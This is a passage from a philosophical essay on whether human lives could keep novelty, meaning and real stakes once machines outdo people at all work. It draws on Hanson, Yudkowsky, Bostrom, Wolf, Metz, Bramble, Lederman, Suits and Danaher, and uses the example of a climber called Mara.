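| 10,000 | about 1.6 x 10^43 times | 101 times |
| 16,200 | about 10^70 times | 163 times |

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Limits To Growth*, puts the number of atoms in our galaxy at about 10^70. Even if a single atom could sustain Mara's first year, and the matter she needed grew in proportion to richness, she would need the whole galaxy after about 16,200 years of compounding growth. With fixed additions, she would need it after about 10^72 years, long after the stars had gone out.

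Richness might grow faster than the amount of matter needed to support it. Yudkowsky considers a case where richness grows as the cube of brain size and must rise by 2% a year. Brains then need to grow tenfold only about every 350 years, but they would still use up the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe in about 28,000 years. That is only three times as long as it would take if richness grew in proportion to brain size.

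Bryan Caplan, another economist, objected to Hanson that economics is about value, not matter, and that in a good enough simulation everyone could rule their own universe. Hanson replied that if today's rate of economic growth continued for ten thousand years, each atom in the galaxy would have to support about one person living 10^140 times better than people do now. A moderately risk-averse person at subsistence level should then give up a guaranteed twentyfold rise in income for a chance to win that life by rolling 69 ten-sided dice and getting all 1s. Nobody would make that choice, so Hanson concludes that no experience is that good for creatures like us. He allows that someone might design creatures for whom an experience could be that good.

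These sums are a strong reason not to demand a constant percentage of improvement. Whether people could be content with fixed additions depends partly on perception. According to Weber's law, a principle of psychology that Yudkowsky mentions, people usually notice a change in a stimulus only if it is large enough relative to the original. By the ten-thousandth year, the fixed addition is about one part in ten thousand of what Mara already has, so she might not notice it.

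Fun doesn't require improvement. A new novel can be fun without being better than the last one. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay said he would be satisfied with ups and downs of a constant size, if they were big enough, because with his poor memory they wouldn't have to keep growing.

### Interest in the mind and in the world

Bostrom distinguishes boredom, a feeling, from boringness, a feature of an activity or a life. In *Deep Utopia* he assumes that mature technology could abolish the feeling, but boringness is harder to deal with. Nobody can discover evolution by natural selection a second time, and if the most important truths are limited in number, a long-lived civilisation might find them early and spend the rest of its existence on details. Something similar already happens within a single life. A small child discovers that objects and other people exist, and few adults learn anything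 so momentous in a year. Bostrom therefore worries more that interesting things will become smaller and rarer than that they will stop altogether.

How serious the risk of running out of fun is depends on what makes something interesting. If being interesting is wholly a matter of fascinating someone, then editing the brain would solve the problem completely. In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky discusses Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who lives as software and has altered himself to love carving table legs. Peer has made 162,329 of them and is perfectly happy. Before that he did original work in mathematics, wrote more than three hundred comic operas, and studied the brain for sixty-seven years. Yudkowsky finds the passage horrifying because Peer learns nothing from the latest leg that he hadn't learned from the others. If Yudkowsky is right to be horrified, some things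 don't deserve fascination even if a mind can be fascinated by them.

Interest plausibly depends on both the world and the mind, as Yudkowsky's account of novelty implies. If it depended only on the world, Peer would be making a mistake, but so would a six-year-old who is delighted by a puzzle that every adult can solve, which is hard to believe.

However, this view has an odd consequence. Suppose that every night Mara erases her memory of the day's climb, along with any skill she gained from it. The same cliff is new to her each morning and just as hard, so she has real fun on it every day for a million years. (A reader of *Continuous Improvement* asked whether technology might let people relive their happiest moment in this way.) Her character stays fixed and she never gets bored, which Williams thought impossible. Yet many people would find this life sadly diminished. Although no single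 day lacks anything, nothing she does on one day can matter to the next. If they are right, it is fairly easy to make fun endless, and the serious worry about a long life is that its days might not build on one another.

### A mind that cannot be bored

Mara could also keep her memories and remove her boredom. If a brain edit lets her enjoy repeating the same afternoon forever, worrying about running out of new ones may seem pointless.

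Some edits of this sort are less troubling than others. Yudkowsky hesitates about stopping people from getting used to good things, because it seems close to tampering with boredom. One of his readers answered that the two are different, since a bored person is tired of reading the same book every day, while a person who has got used to things receives a new book every day and no longer feels glad. Removing Mara's boredom would help her not to mind a lack of novelty, whereas stopping her from getting used to good things would help her enjoy novelty that is really there. The latter edit would also weaken the case for endless percentage growth.

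One defence of boredom is that it is useful. *Against Against Boredom* describes an imaginary agent that tries to keep as many future states as possible within its reach, as a simplified model of why eliminating boredom would be objectionable. The argument in the post's discussion is that removing boredom would make people feel better but reduce their well-being, since boredom leads them to accept temporary setbacks for the sake of something better. This is a weak claim in the sense used earlier, and a good one in the present world. In Mara's town, though, an AI system could tell her when she was stuck, so she would not need an unpleasant feeling to alert her.

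Yudkowsky says in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) that he values novelty for its own sake. He doesn't want people to tire of breathing, which is too basic to vary, or of thinking, which is so general that a person can do it for ever without having the same thought twice. In activities between these extremes, he wants a steady trickle of novelty. He says evolution may have given people boredom to make them explore, but people now care about exploring whether or not it brings other benefits.

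Yudkowsky argues that not every intelligent being would need something like boredom to avoid getting stuck. Every agent has to divide its effort between looking for better options and using the best one it has found. An efficient agent with no taste for novelty would search hard at the start, while discoveries were still valuable, and then repeat the best option it had found indefinitely. He imagines aliens who play the most exciting level of the most exciting video game ever made over and over while unconscious machines look for a better one.

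In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky applies this to the whole future. He imagines a mind with almost all human values except the dislike of repetition. It would find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. He believes this one omission would remove nearly everything worthwhile from the future, which is one of his reasons for thinking that a future shaped by an AI system with slightly wrong goals could be almost worthless.

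Some of Yudkowsky's critics would accept the repetition. A commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* saw no reason why people shouldn't turn themselves into "orgasmium", matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible, once they had met their obligations to prevent suffering elsewhere. Another, on *Complex Novelty*, was more horrified by an eternity of proving theorems that made his life no easier. Against these readers, the repeated moment begs the question, because it relies on the judgement that such a future would be nearly worthless, which they deny. Yudkowsky also cannot say that they would regret their choice, because the moment feels as good the billionth time as the first.

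Yudkowsky isn't really trying to convert them, though. He holds that the standard people use to judge futures exists only in human minds, and that a being without it would feel no pressure to adopt it. Readers who already dislike the repetition can fairly conclude from the example that they care about variety as well as pleasure, but not that everyone does. A commenter asked him whether he was describing the human concept of boredom or only his own, given how many people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year.

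Even people who share Yudkowsky's reaction can doubt that almost all value would be lost. If the best moment is worth 1 the first time and each repetition is worth half as much as the one before, the total never exceeds 2, and a varied future would eventually be better by any margin. But if the value falls to a half and stays there, a million repetitions are worth about half a million, which is half as much as a million different moments that are each as good as the best. Lamont's water seems to fit this second pattern, and one of Yudkowsky's readers thought the same of eating strawberries every six months. The repeated moment supports the view that variety adds value. To show that a future without variety would be almost worthless, Yudkowsky would also need to show that the value of each repetition falls towards zero.

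People with different tastes may be able to live with this disagreement. One commenter compared players who enjoy thousands of rounds of the racing game *Mario Kart* with those who always need the newest and most elaborate *Final Fantasy*. He suggested that if the first group needs far fewer resources to stay happy, the two groups could split the available resources equally. The second group would use up its half at an accelerating rate, while the first would keep playing for much longer.

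## What it is for a life to have consequences that matter

If Mara erased her memory of each day's climb, she could enjoy the same cliff for a million years, but nothing she did on one day would matter to the next. In "Emotional Involvement" (2009), Yudkowsky explains why he warns against a milder version of this life, a series of excellent but unconnected video games. Such games are a lot of fun, but once a player stops playing one, having saved its world makes no difference to the rest of her life. Yudkowsky says some games have brought him to tears but still moved him less than helping one real person.

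Part of his explanation is that evolution attached people's strongest feelings to events that had large consequences for their ancestors, such as falling in love or seeing a child in danger, so he expects a life of disconnected episodes to be a life of weak passions. In Mara's town, a brain edit could solve that problem by making her passions as strong as she liked. The rest of his explanation is that in a life story, earlier events change what later ones mean, as when two friends quarrel and make up twenty years later. Someone who plays ten unconnected games could play them in any order and have much the same life.

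A person's life can form a story even if she isn't useful to anyone. Suppose Mara teaches Ines to climb, and ten years later Ines leads her up a route that Mara could never have led herself. The lessons and the later climb are part of the same story, even if a machine would have taught Ines better. Machines are a greater threat to consequences beyond Mara's own story, where her actions make the world better than it would otherwise have been.

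### Felt meaning, meaning and purpose

Felt meaning is a person's sense that her life has meaning. Meaning in life is the way in which her life really does matter or have a point. George Bailey, in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, has meaning without feeling it. He is close to suicide because he thinks his life has been worthless, until an angel shows him how much worse off everyone would be if he had never lived. Someone who has devoted herself to a marriage that is secretly a fraud may feel that her life has meaning when it doesn't.

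Purpose is having aims that organise what one does, so a thief who spends ten years planning a robbery has a great deal of it. Philosophers disagree about whether purpose is a kind of meaning. In *Asymmetric Welfarism about Meaning in Life*, Stevenson describes Joshua Thomas's view that people use "meaningful" for two different features, purposeful activity and a contribution to something of great value, and that a life with either one deserves the word. Stevenson treats purpose and meaning as separate ways of assessing a life. He suspects that people first find a life meaningful because of something in it, and only afterwards decide that this was its purpose.

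A drug could make people in Mara's town feel that their lives are meaningful, and anyone can adopt a purpose. Giving people lives that have meaning is harder, and how much harder depends on what meaning in life consists in.

### Wolf, Metz and Bramble

The American philosopher Susan Wolf (2007) argues in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* that meaning comes from "loving objects worthy of love and engaging with them in a positive way". It therefore depends on both the person's attitude and the worth of what she does. A chapter summary from Oxford University Press lists Gandhi, Mother Teresa and Einstein among Wolf's models. Her account deals well with Richard Taylor's case in which the gods make Sisyphus love rolling his stone up the hill for ever. This Sisyphus feels as much meaning as he could want, but Wolf can say that his life lacks meaning because the stone is not worth his devotion.

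Wolf's account has more trouble with people who do good without loving the work. *Meaning in Consequences* (Wells 2015) discusses Thaddeus Metz's example of a Mother Teresa who helps people enormously but feels alienated from her work. Wolf's account seems to imply that this woman's life has little meaning, which is hard to believe.

It is also hard to say which objects are worthy. A reader complains in *Susan Wolf on Meaning in Life* (2016) that it isn't quite clear what Wolf means by an "object". Serio argues in *If Goldfish Give Us Meaning in Life, What's Next?* (2020) that Wolf changed her account while answering critics. Wolf holds in *Meaning in Life* (2014) that nobody can settle what is worthy from a totally neutral and impersonal point of view. That seems right about Ines, who deserves more love from Mara than from a stranger. But Wolf's view also makes it harder to say that a man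 who lives for his goldfish has made a mistake.

In *Meaning in Life* (2013), Metz argues that a life gains meaning when a person directs her reason positively towards the fundamental conditions of human existence, roughly those that explain or shape many others. Darwin's life is a good example because natural selection explains so much about living things. Counting the hairs on every dog in London would also uncover new facts, but not fundamental ones.

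Metz also cares how a person brings good about. He borrows from Nozick an imaginary "result machine", which produces any result its user could have produced. Metz thinks that a life of pressing its button would be less meaningful than a life of doing the work, even if people ought to press it. Similarly, he says that someone who labours in a poor community that Oxfam wants to help has a more meaningful life than someone who sends Oxfam a cheque from an inheritance, even if the cheque does slightly more good. Many people would agree with him about both cases. His theory is less convincing about a gardener who spends forty years making one lovely garden, because Metz must either rank her life low or find some fundamental theme in her work.

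In *Consequentialism about Meaning in Life*, Ben Bramble (2015) argues that a person's life is meaningful at a given time if her surviving then would be good in some way, and meaningful as a whole if the world is better in some way for her having existed. Neither condition requires love or reason. Only what she would actually do counts, so a millionaire who would never give his spare millions to Oxfam gets no meaning from being able to.

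George Bailey and the alienated Mother Teresa both fit Bramble's account well. But Stevenson changes the film so that the angel shows George a man called Bob, who would have taken George's place and done all the same good. George does exactly what he does in the original film, but the world is no better for his having existed, so Bramble seems to have to say that his life as a whole had no meaning.

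Bramble counts benefits to the person herself, so he thinks almost every human life is meaningful. Mara's happy days would therefore give her life some meaning even if she never helped anyone. Stevenson thinks this is too generous, since enjoying chocolate adds nothing to the meaning of a person's life. He cites Metz's example of a mother who gives her food to her son although it would do her slightly more good than him. If her own welfare counted equally, she would make her life more meaningful by eating the food herself. Stevenson therefore counts only effects on others, a view he defends again in *Consequentialism, Welfarism, and Meaning in Life* (2024). On that view, Mara has to make somebody else better off for her life to have meaning, and the machines may leave her no way to do it.

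### Counterfactual difference

Bob asks how to measure what a person contributes. One measure is counterfactual difference, or how much better the outcome is than if the person had not acted. Suppose a doctor takes a post at a hospital and saves 100 patients. If she had turned it down, her replacement would have saved 98. Her counterfactual difference is 2 lives, although she saved 100 people.

The result depends heavily on the alternative. In the second row of the table, the replacement instead goes to a clinic that would otherwise have had no doctor. In the last two rows, a machine would have treated the patients.

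| If the doctor takes the post | If she turns it down | Her difference |
|---|---|---|
| She saves 100 | The replacement saves 98 | +2 |
| She saves 100, and the replacement saves 40 at the clinic | The replacement saves 98, and nobody saves the 40 | +42 |
| She saves 100 | A machine saves 100 | 0 |
| She saves 100 | A machine saves 103 | −3 |

The difference an act makes, compared with what would happen otherwise, is usually the right measure for deciding what to do. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines a hundred miners trapped in a flooding shaft. Four people can save them by standing on a platform that raises a lift. Suppose Mara could be one of the four, or could go elsewhere and save ten other people by herself. If she goes elsewhere, a fifth rescuer will take her place on the platform. If she credits herself with saving a quarter of the miners, joining the four looks better, because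 25 is more than 10. But she should go elsewhere, because the miners will live either way and the other ten will die unless she saves them.

The same measure gives an odd result when we use it to judge the people on the platform. If a fifth rescuer is standing by, each of the four makes no difference by this measure, yet a hundred miners are alive because of what they did together. Mara could use counterfactual difference to decide where to go and still deny that it measures how much the rescuers' lives mattered.

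### The redundancy argument

The argument that machines would take meaning out of human lives applies this measure to lives:

1. A life has meaning in so far as the person makes a valuable difference.
2. Her difference is how much better things are than they would otherwise have been.
3. In a post-instrumental world, machines would otherwise have done whatever she does, at least as well.
4. So in a post-instrumental world, human lives lose this meaning.

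The conclusion concerns only one kind of meaning. Lives without it could still be full of pleasure and beauty, but if the premises were true, its absence would be a real loss.

Bostrom answers a similar worry about Metz's theory, on which a meaningful life requires being oriented towards the good in a way that actually produces value. He accepts that life in a deep utopia would not meet this condition, but asks why it isn't enough that people there could love and appreciate the good around them, with better opportunities to do so than anyone has now. His own theory, "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose", allows a life to be meaningful without actively producing good. If he is right, premise 1 leaves out a source of meaning. But appreciating the good does not by itself make anything better, so his reply does not show that these lives would have consequences that matter.

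### Causing a good result and being needed for it

Premise 2 equates being needed with making a contribution. Suppose Mara pulls a drowning child from a pond while a friend stands beside her, ready to do it if she doesn't. Stevenson reports Bramble's point that in one sense Mara has done nothing good, because the child would have lived anyway. Wolf calls such a rescue good in the "ordinary" sense, and reserves the "robust" sense for good that nobody else would have done. Stevenson does not think the friend's readiness makes Mara's action any less meaningful. Mara is still the one who saved the child, and the child's parents would presumably thank her rather than the friend.

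Harvey Lederman gives a similar example in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* (2025), an essay on what superhuman machines would do to human values. Suppose an alien discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming. Lederman doesn't think this would make Fleming's life any worse, since Fleming still relieved an enormous amount of human suffering. He concludes that a discovery matters because of what it brings about, including the discoverer's joy and understanding, and not because of who made it first. But the alien never gave penicillin to humans, so Fleming was still needed. To resemble Mara's machines, the alien would have to be in orbit with a shipload of penicillin, ready to deliver it if Fleming failed. Fleming would then still have caused the recoveries, but they would have happened even without him.

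The distinction between causing and being needed weakens the redundancy argument, since a contribution can matter even if someone else was ready to make it. But it helps Mara little, because a rescue drone would normally reach the child first, and she could cause the rescue only if the drone were held back. If machines are better than people, holding them back makes outcomes worse. In the last row of the table, three patients die so that a human doctor can save the rest, and a decent doctor would refuse the post. Causing good without being needed seems worth having only when a person does about as well as the machine, or when little is at stake.

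### Difficulty and competence

Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) offers another way to attack Premise 1. It argues that an achievement consists of a difficult process and a product, which the person must bring about competently, with enough understanding of what she is doing. Someone who invents a drug by accidentally knocking over two jars has not achieved much. The product need not be valuable apart from the achievement, which is why running a marathon counts. This definition does not depend on what would have happened otherwise, so Mara's climb is an achievement even though a machine could have lifted her to the top.

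Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes in "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024) that it is probably a mistake to believe a task is meaningless simply because an AI could do it better. Most people are not the best in the world at anything, and this doesn't seem to bother them much. He might spend a day trying to cycle up a mountain faster, without minding that others are far better at it. He also thinks that meaning comes mostly from relationships, not from economic work.

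This is convincing about cycling but less so about medicine. A village needs its doctor even if she isn't the best in the world, because the best doctor can't be everywhere, but a machine could be in every village at once. Amodei acknowledges that people who are not the best can still contribute economically today, but that would no longer be true in Mara's world.

John Danaher and Sven Nyholm describe a different threat in "Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap" (2021). As machines do more of a job, the results may improve, but people may contribute too little to claim them as an achievement. They present this as the inverse of the better-known responsibility gap, in which a machine does harm and nobody seems to be to blame. For example, a hospital might find more tumours after its radiologist switches from reading scans to approving a machine's readings, but she would have less to be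 proud of.

There can be an achievement gap even where people are still needed. If the law requires the radiologist's signature, no patient gets treated without her, but signing is hardly an achievement. Mara's climb is an achievement even though nobody needs her to do it, because the cliff is hard to climb and she climbs it well. Danaher and Nyholm are concerned with work, but people may find achievements elsewhere. In *Building a Postwork Utopia*, Danaher (2017) had already suggested giving games a larger role in a good life.

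Stevenson doubts that difficulty adds meaning. Composing came easily to Mozart, while Beethoven revised his scores again and again, but we don't think this made Beethoven's life more meaningful. Nobody would rank the life of Florence Foster Jenkins, who struggled and sacrificed to sing but sang terribly, above that of Ella Fitzgerald, who sang superbly with much less effort. Stevenson suggests that people think less of the result machine because its user hasn't earned the results, and he sees no reason why meaning should have to be earned.

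His examples show that difficulty matters less than the quality of what a person produces, but not that it counts for nothing. If two composers wrote equally good quartets, we could reasonably think that the one who found it harder had achieved more. Bradford can also reply that Jenkins lacked the competence that achievement requires. So Mara can still have achievement, but it differs from what she has lost according to the redundancy argument, because her climb leaves nobody else better off.

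### Goods that need a particular person

Premise 3 is false of some goods. If a friend wants to have dinner with Mara, even a witty robot can't provide that. Stevenson quotes a similar example about marriage from Peter Railton. A friend asks Juan why he spends so much energy on his wife when other people need help more. Juan answers that the world is better when people can have relationships like theirs. Because Juan is one of the two people in that marriage, nobody else could have produced it in his place.

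Consequentialists about meaning, who hold that a life's meaning depends on its results, could try to extend this view to everything people do. Wells shows how in a reply to Metz's point about the result machine. G. E. Moore held that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts, so hard work might make a good result better even if the work has no value of its own. Similarly, one could say that a meal cooked by Mara is a different and better outcome than an identical meal cooked by a machine. No machine could produce a meal cooked by Mara, so she would always make a difference.

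That is too easy, because it would apply equally to Peer's 162,329 table legs. Wells himself says that consequentialists can adjust their theory to match nearly any rival's verdicts, and he quotes Elizabeth Anderson's complaint that this kind of adjustment treats as a brute fact something that "begs for an explanation". In friendship, the explanation is that someone loves the person and wants her company. Parents who want a drawing by their own child have a similar reason to care who made it, but a stranger with pneumonia has no such reason to care who cures him.

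The friendship reply also depends on which alternative we compare with. If Mara had never lived, her friends would have made other friends and might have been just as happy. But if she died tomorrow, they would miss her, and nobody could replace her. Bramble's two definitions separate these comparisons. Mara's survival is clearly good for her friends, but it is less clear how much they gained from her being born. People who wonder whether they matter to their friends are probably thinking about being missed, so friendship is still a good answer to the redundancy argument.

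Parenthood is a harder case because a child has needs as well as attachments. Bostrom worries about parents who do the work themselves when machines could do it better. Lederman replies that the needs involved are often small, and that the value of helping one another might outweigh the robot's better performance. This is plausible if Mara reads Ines a bedtime story badly, but not if she misses the signs of meningitis. Lederman adds that even if Bostrom is right about the chores, people could still love each other without doing them.

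### A loss that may be worth accepting

People would therefore keep their achievements and friendships, but machines would take over much of the work of meeting strangers' serious needs. Lederman calls this work service and thinks it is good in itself, so he accepts that its disappearance would be a real loss, but he denies that it would make the world worse overall. He says that most jobs are bad, and that it would be a strange sort of narcissism to mourn the end of other people's suffering because it took away one's chance to be a hero. He expects love, friendship and new works of art to more than make up for the loss.

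Lederman compares it to the decline of the dialects of Val Camonica, the valley in the Italian Alps where his wife's parents live. The dialects have separate words for boiled chestnuts, dried chestnuts and chestnut-flour porridge, because people there once depended on chestnuts for food. Young people no longer speak them. He thinks this loss deserves grief, but not even the old people want to go back to a time when they couldn't be sure of a meal.

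This seems a fair view of service, although Lederman doesn't explain how to weigh it against love or art. Hammerton made the same complaint about Bostrom. Jason Polak, one of Lederman's readers, objected that Lederman was too hopeful about other people, since most of them need real objectives and not just games. Lederman answered that academics like himself may depend more on their work for meaning than other people do.

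He also fears losing his place in the pursuit of human knowledge, even if his help were still needed and welcome. He regards his own research as a small contribution, but he understands enough of the whole to feel part of it. He would lose that if superintelligent machines did work that he could follow no better than a cockroach can follow ours, which he thinks might happen. Good explanations might restore some of it, so the loss would be smaller if the machines tried to make their work understandable.

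Mathematicians have particular reason to think about this. Lederman quotes Akshay Venkatesh, a 2018 Fields medallist, as saying that mechanising thought "will alter our understanding of what mathematics is". Lederman thinks Venkatesh is suggesting that mathematics might come to be more about human understanding than about getting answers.

William Thurston had reached a similar view without any superhuman machine. In "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" (1994), he recalled proving so many theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, that other mathematicians began to leave the field and advised students to avoid it, though he thought it still had interesting questions. He came to believe that people wanted ways of understanding the subject more than a list of his results, and in later work he put more effort into sharing how he thought. He interpreted the controversy over the computer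 proof of the four-colour theorem the same way. People wanted to understand why the theorem was true, even though few doubted that it was.

Understanding is another good that needs a particular person, since a machine cannot understand a proof on Mara's behalf. It could explain the proof to her, or edit her brain so that she understood it, but the understanding would still be hers. A mathematician in her world could therefore have a rich intellectual life studying what machines had found. This would be less consoling to someone who wanted to make discoveries. Lederman says that he was trained to produce knowledge, not just acquire it, and he sympathises with Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016 and later retired. Lee said that even if he became the best player, there would still be an opponent that nobody could defeat.

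Lederman suspects that a later culture will rightly revise values that he and Lee hold. He points out that people still compete at the high jump although aircraft go higher. Polak replied that spectators want to see a person jump, whereas with intellectual work they want the result. Lederman accepted that people mostly see it that way at present, but thought they might come to value the human activity for itself. Another reader, the physicist Alex Fischer, planned to look for discoveries in deep caves if machines outdid him at physics. He thinks deep caves are the last places where people can be the first to map something, and he expected that to remain true until robots improved.

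## What could give people real stakes when machines do the work

Once robots can map deep caves, as they already can in Mara's town, people who want to be the first to do something will have to look elsewhere. If Mara wants her success or failure to matter, she can take up tasks that people have made hard on purpose, look for tasks that no machine could do for her, become as capable as the machines, or ask the machines to keep out of the way. Each option has defenders, but it works only if it gives her a real stake, meaning that she or somebody else gains or loses something depending on what she does.

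### Games and unnecessary obstacles

The philosopher Bernard Suits defended games in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a dialogue whose hero is the idle grasshopper of Aesop's fable. Suits defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Danaher uses golf to explain the definition's three parts. The goal of getting a ball into a hole makes sense apart from the game. The rules forbid the easiest method, which is to walk over and drop the ball in. Golfers accept the rules because there would be no game without them. Mara's climbing also fits the definition, because she wants to reach the top of the cliff and refuses the easy ways up.

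Suits's Grasshopper claims that playing games would be the ideal life. He imagines a utopia where people can have any object at once and scientists have nothing left to discover. A man there called John Striver misses work and decides to build a house. Because he could have a house without building one, his carpentry is an obstacle he has chosen, and he is playing a game. So is someone who works out a scientific result he could look up. The Grasshopper's games therefore include almost anything difficult that people do in utopia, not only pastimes like golf.

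That may show that games are all people would have left, but not that games are good. For that, Danaher draws on Thomas Hurka's "Games and the Good" (2006), which gives two reasons for thinking they are. The first is an analogy between achievement and knowledge. Newton's laws are more worth knowing than a set of separate facts about falling objects, because the laws connect and explain the facts. Similarly, Hurka thinks it is better to reach a goal through many interdependent steps than in one, and a game's designer can make the steps as intricate as she likes. The second reason comes from Aristotle, who ranked activities done for their own sake above those done for a result. Getting a ball into a hole produces nothing of value, so all the value of golf must lie in playing it.

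Games offer real difficulty and real failure, even when the result is worth nothing. A chess player is really trying to win and can really lose, so she isn't pretending in the way a child playing pirates pretends that there is treasure. But the result matters only to people who care about chess, so the stakes are only as large as their interest in the game.

Hurka himself thinks a life of games would be an inferior kind of flourishing, because it would cut the players off from things like moral good and truth. Danaher replies that people pursue those things only because the world is imperfect. Moral projects need people who suffer, and research needs ignorance, so it makes no sense to want either in a utopia. That may be so, but Mara could be glad that nobody is ill and still have lost something. Lederman makes the same point about service.

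Suits wasn't sure that people could be happy playing games if they knew they had nothing else to do, and he gave his hero, the Grasshopper, the same doubts. Near the end of the book, the Grasshopper has a vision of utopians who decide that life isn't worth living if it is only a game. They persuade themselves that houses built by hand are better than houses made by machines, and that solved scientific problems need solving again. Finally they ban the machines.

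In *Book Review*, Alexander doubts that sport would stay interesting. Suppose a computer could predict from a weight-lifter's genes and training plan exactly how much she would lift in two years. The gold medal would go to whoever followed the plan most closely, and a rival might lose it by missing a session for his mother's funeral. If athletes had robot bodies, the richest would win, unless officials could agree on what counted as an unfair advantage. This is a serious problem for competitions but a smaller one for achievement. Most people who run marathons already know that they won't win, and Mara's overhang would be no easier to climb if a computer had predicted that she would manage it.

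### Which purposes are cheating?

Alexander arranges Bostrom's suggestions by how strict a person is about cheating. Someone who objects only to direct brain stimulation could spend her days drinking tea or reading great books, with her taste enhanced to match the books. Bostrom suggests that the 162,330th cup of tea may be as good as one drunk a century earlier, which seems to be a joke about Peer's 162,329 table legs. These pleasures might last, but they give her nothing to succeed or fail at.

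People who want to be able to fail need a task. Bostrom suggests that AI systems could design tasks that use all of a person's abilities, and calls what these tasks provide "artificial purpose". One might object that this is like an Easter egg hunt, where adults hide eggs so that children can have fun finding them. The defence, as with games, is that the eggs may still be hard to find. Alexander points out that people can already take a helicopter up Everest, but climbers don't think this makes it pointless to go on foot.

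Some people will also want to make a difference to someone else. In Bostrom's example, one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, and alters her own brain if necessary to keep the pledge. The climber can now save her from sadness. The pledger benefits too, because she has made a difference by giving the climber a purpose. Alexander finds this a little gimmicky and suggests that a sporting contest a whole community cares about, such as the World Cup, would be more natural.

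The two cases differ in why people care about the result. Football fans want their team to win because they love the team, and they would want it even if the players had plenty of other things to do. The person who makes the pledge wants the climb only so that the climber will have a reason to make it. If she cared about the climber, she could cancel the pledge and save them both the trouble. So a purpose seems to avoid the charge of cheating when the people it serves have their own reason to want the result.

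Rituals and duties to the dead do better on this test. A robot can't fast for someone on Yom Kippur. If a grandmother hoped that her descendants would remember her, only they can fulfill that hope, and she didn't have it just to keep them busy. Alexander has doubts about the religious cases. If cleverer people could find out which religion was true, worship might become a routine chore like filing a tax return, and he asks how anyone could pray without unmet needs. These doubts don't apply to the grandmother's wish, but it gives her family only a small stake, and a hedonist would say that granting it does her no good, since she will never know.

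Alexander adds politics, which Bostrom barely discusses. People will still disagree about how to live together however rich they become, for example about whether to allow places where nobody will be rescued. A machine might give better answers, but people could still have good reason to want to decide for themselves.

None of this gives people an interesting and unique way to help large numbers of living people. Alexander replies that most people don't have one now and are just getting by. He is right that few people are revolutionaries or great inventors, but his reply overlooks nurses and plumbers, whose patients and customers need them even though their work is neither unique nor historic.

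### Enhanced people or virtual worlds

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), Danaher describes two ways for people to respond when machines outdo them. In the "cyborg utopia", people merge with technology to keep up. In the "virtual utopia", they leave the important practical work to machines and put their efforts into worlds of their own making. Even without a computer simulation, people playing a game in a field can be in a virtual world in his sense, if they know that little outside the game depends on who wins.

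Danaher sees real attractions in the cyborg utopia, because people would go on discovering things and solving important problems. But he worries that it might take a long time to arrive, make people more dependent on machines, and prolong the competition for work that automation could have ended. He prefers the virtual utopia and argues that friendships, skills and virtues can be real in a virtual world, unlike the friendships in Nozick's tank.

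Enhancement would also solve only part of Mara's problem. Even if it made her as good a doctor as the best machine, her patients would do equally well if any of a million other equally good minds took her place. She would be like the doctor whose replacement would have saved 98 patients out of 100, as many people are today. That would still be better than her present position, because no one would have to hold back a better doctor to let her work.

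The virtual utopia is not meant to restore large stakes. Danaher's earlier chapter cites a list by Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog of four goods that work provides besides money: excellence, community, social contribution and status. People can find excellence, community and status in games, but social contribution is much harder to find there, apart from the pleasure players give each other and their audience. So the virtual utopia suits people who mainly want to be good at something, but not those who want to be useful.

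### Keeping the machines off the field

In his Culture novels, the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks imagined a world much like Mara's. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman have named Banks among their preferred authors. The Culture is so rich that it has no use for money. Its people live in perfect health for about four hundred years, and glands in their brains release pleasant drugs on command. Vast artificial intelligences called Minds run the ships and the cities.

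Yudkowsky's *Amputation of Destiny* (2008) criticises the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's novels that is run by superintelligent AIs called Minds. Yudkowsky objects to the Minds being there at all, because they take over the role of main character, whereas the usual complaint is that they manipulate people. He compares them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories, who can defeat the White Witch without the four children who come to help. He asks readers whether they would prefer to have the same wealth, health and freedom without any Minds around, and expects that many would.

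The Culture's people justify their easy lives by their good works among less fortunate civilisations. Yudkowsky thinks this cannot be enough, because the Minds could do the same work better and faster. He wants either to keep superintelligences out of the setting where people live their lives, or to create people with different emotions who wouldn't mind being outclassed. He still wants people to be able to become more intelligent at a pace that suits them, and eventually grow into Minds themselves.

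One of Yudkowsky's readers objected that among six billion people, somebody will want to become a Mind straight away, and everyone else will then live in that person's shadow. Yudkowsky suggested that time might run at different speeds for different people, so that nobody would have to worry about falling behind. Another reader asked to be sent to the Culture, and said that people who need to be needed should change themselves instead.

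Yudkowsky makes a related point about skills in "Living By Your Own Strength" (2008). According to the summary in *Seq Rerun Living By Your Own Strength*, he observes that hunter-gatherers strung their own bows and whittled their own flutes, while modern people depend on tools they don't understand and couldn't make. He argues that civilisation needs this specialisation now, but that a society with power to spare could let people gain new strengths of their own. Readers objected that hunter-gatherers also divided their labour, and that specialists get more done. The second objection has little force in Mara's town, where nobody has to be efficient.

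In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky instead explains living by one's own strength as being able to steer one's own future, even if imperfectly. This better explains what the Culture lacks. Mara could make her own flute and still have everything important about her life settled by a machine, or she could buy a flute from a shop and still run her life well.

A more moderate proposal is to build AI systems as tools that wait for instructions rather than agents that pursue goals on their own. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, want governments to prioritize tools that increase people's autonomy. They are mainly concerned about safety, inequality and the environment, but they also cite John Maynard Keynes's 1930 warning that, once the economic problem was solved, mankind would be "deprived of its traditional purpose".

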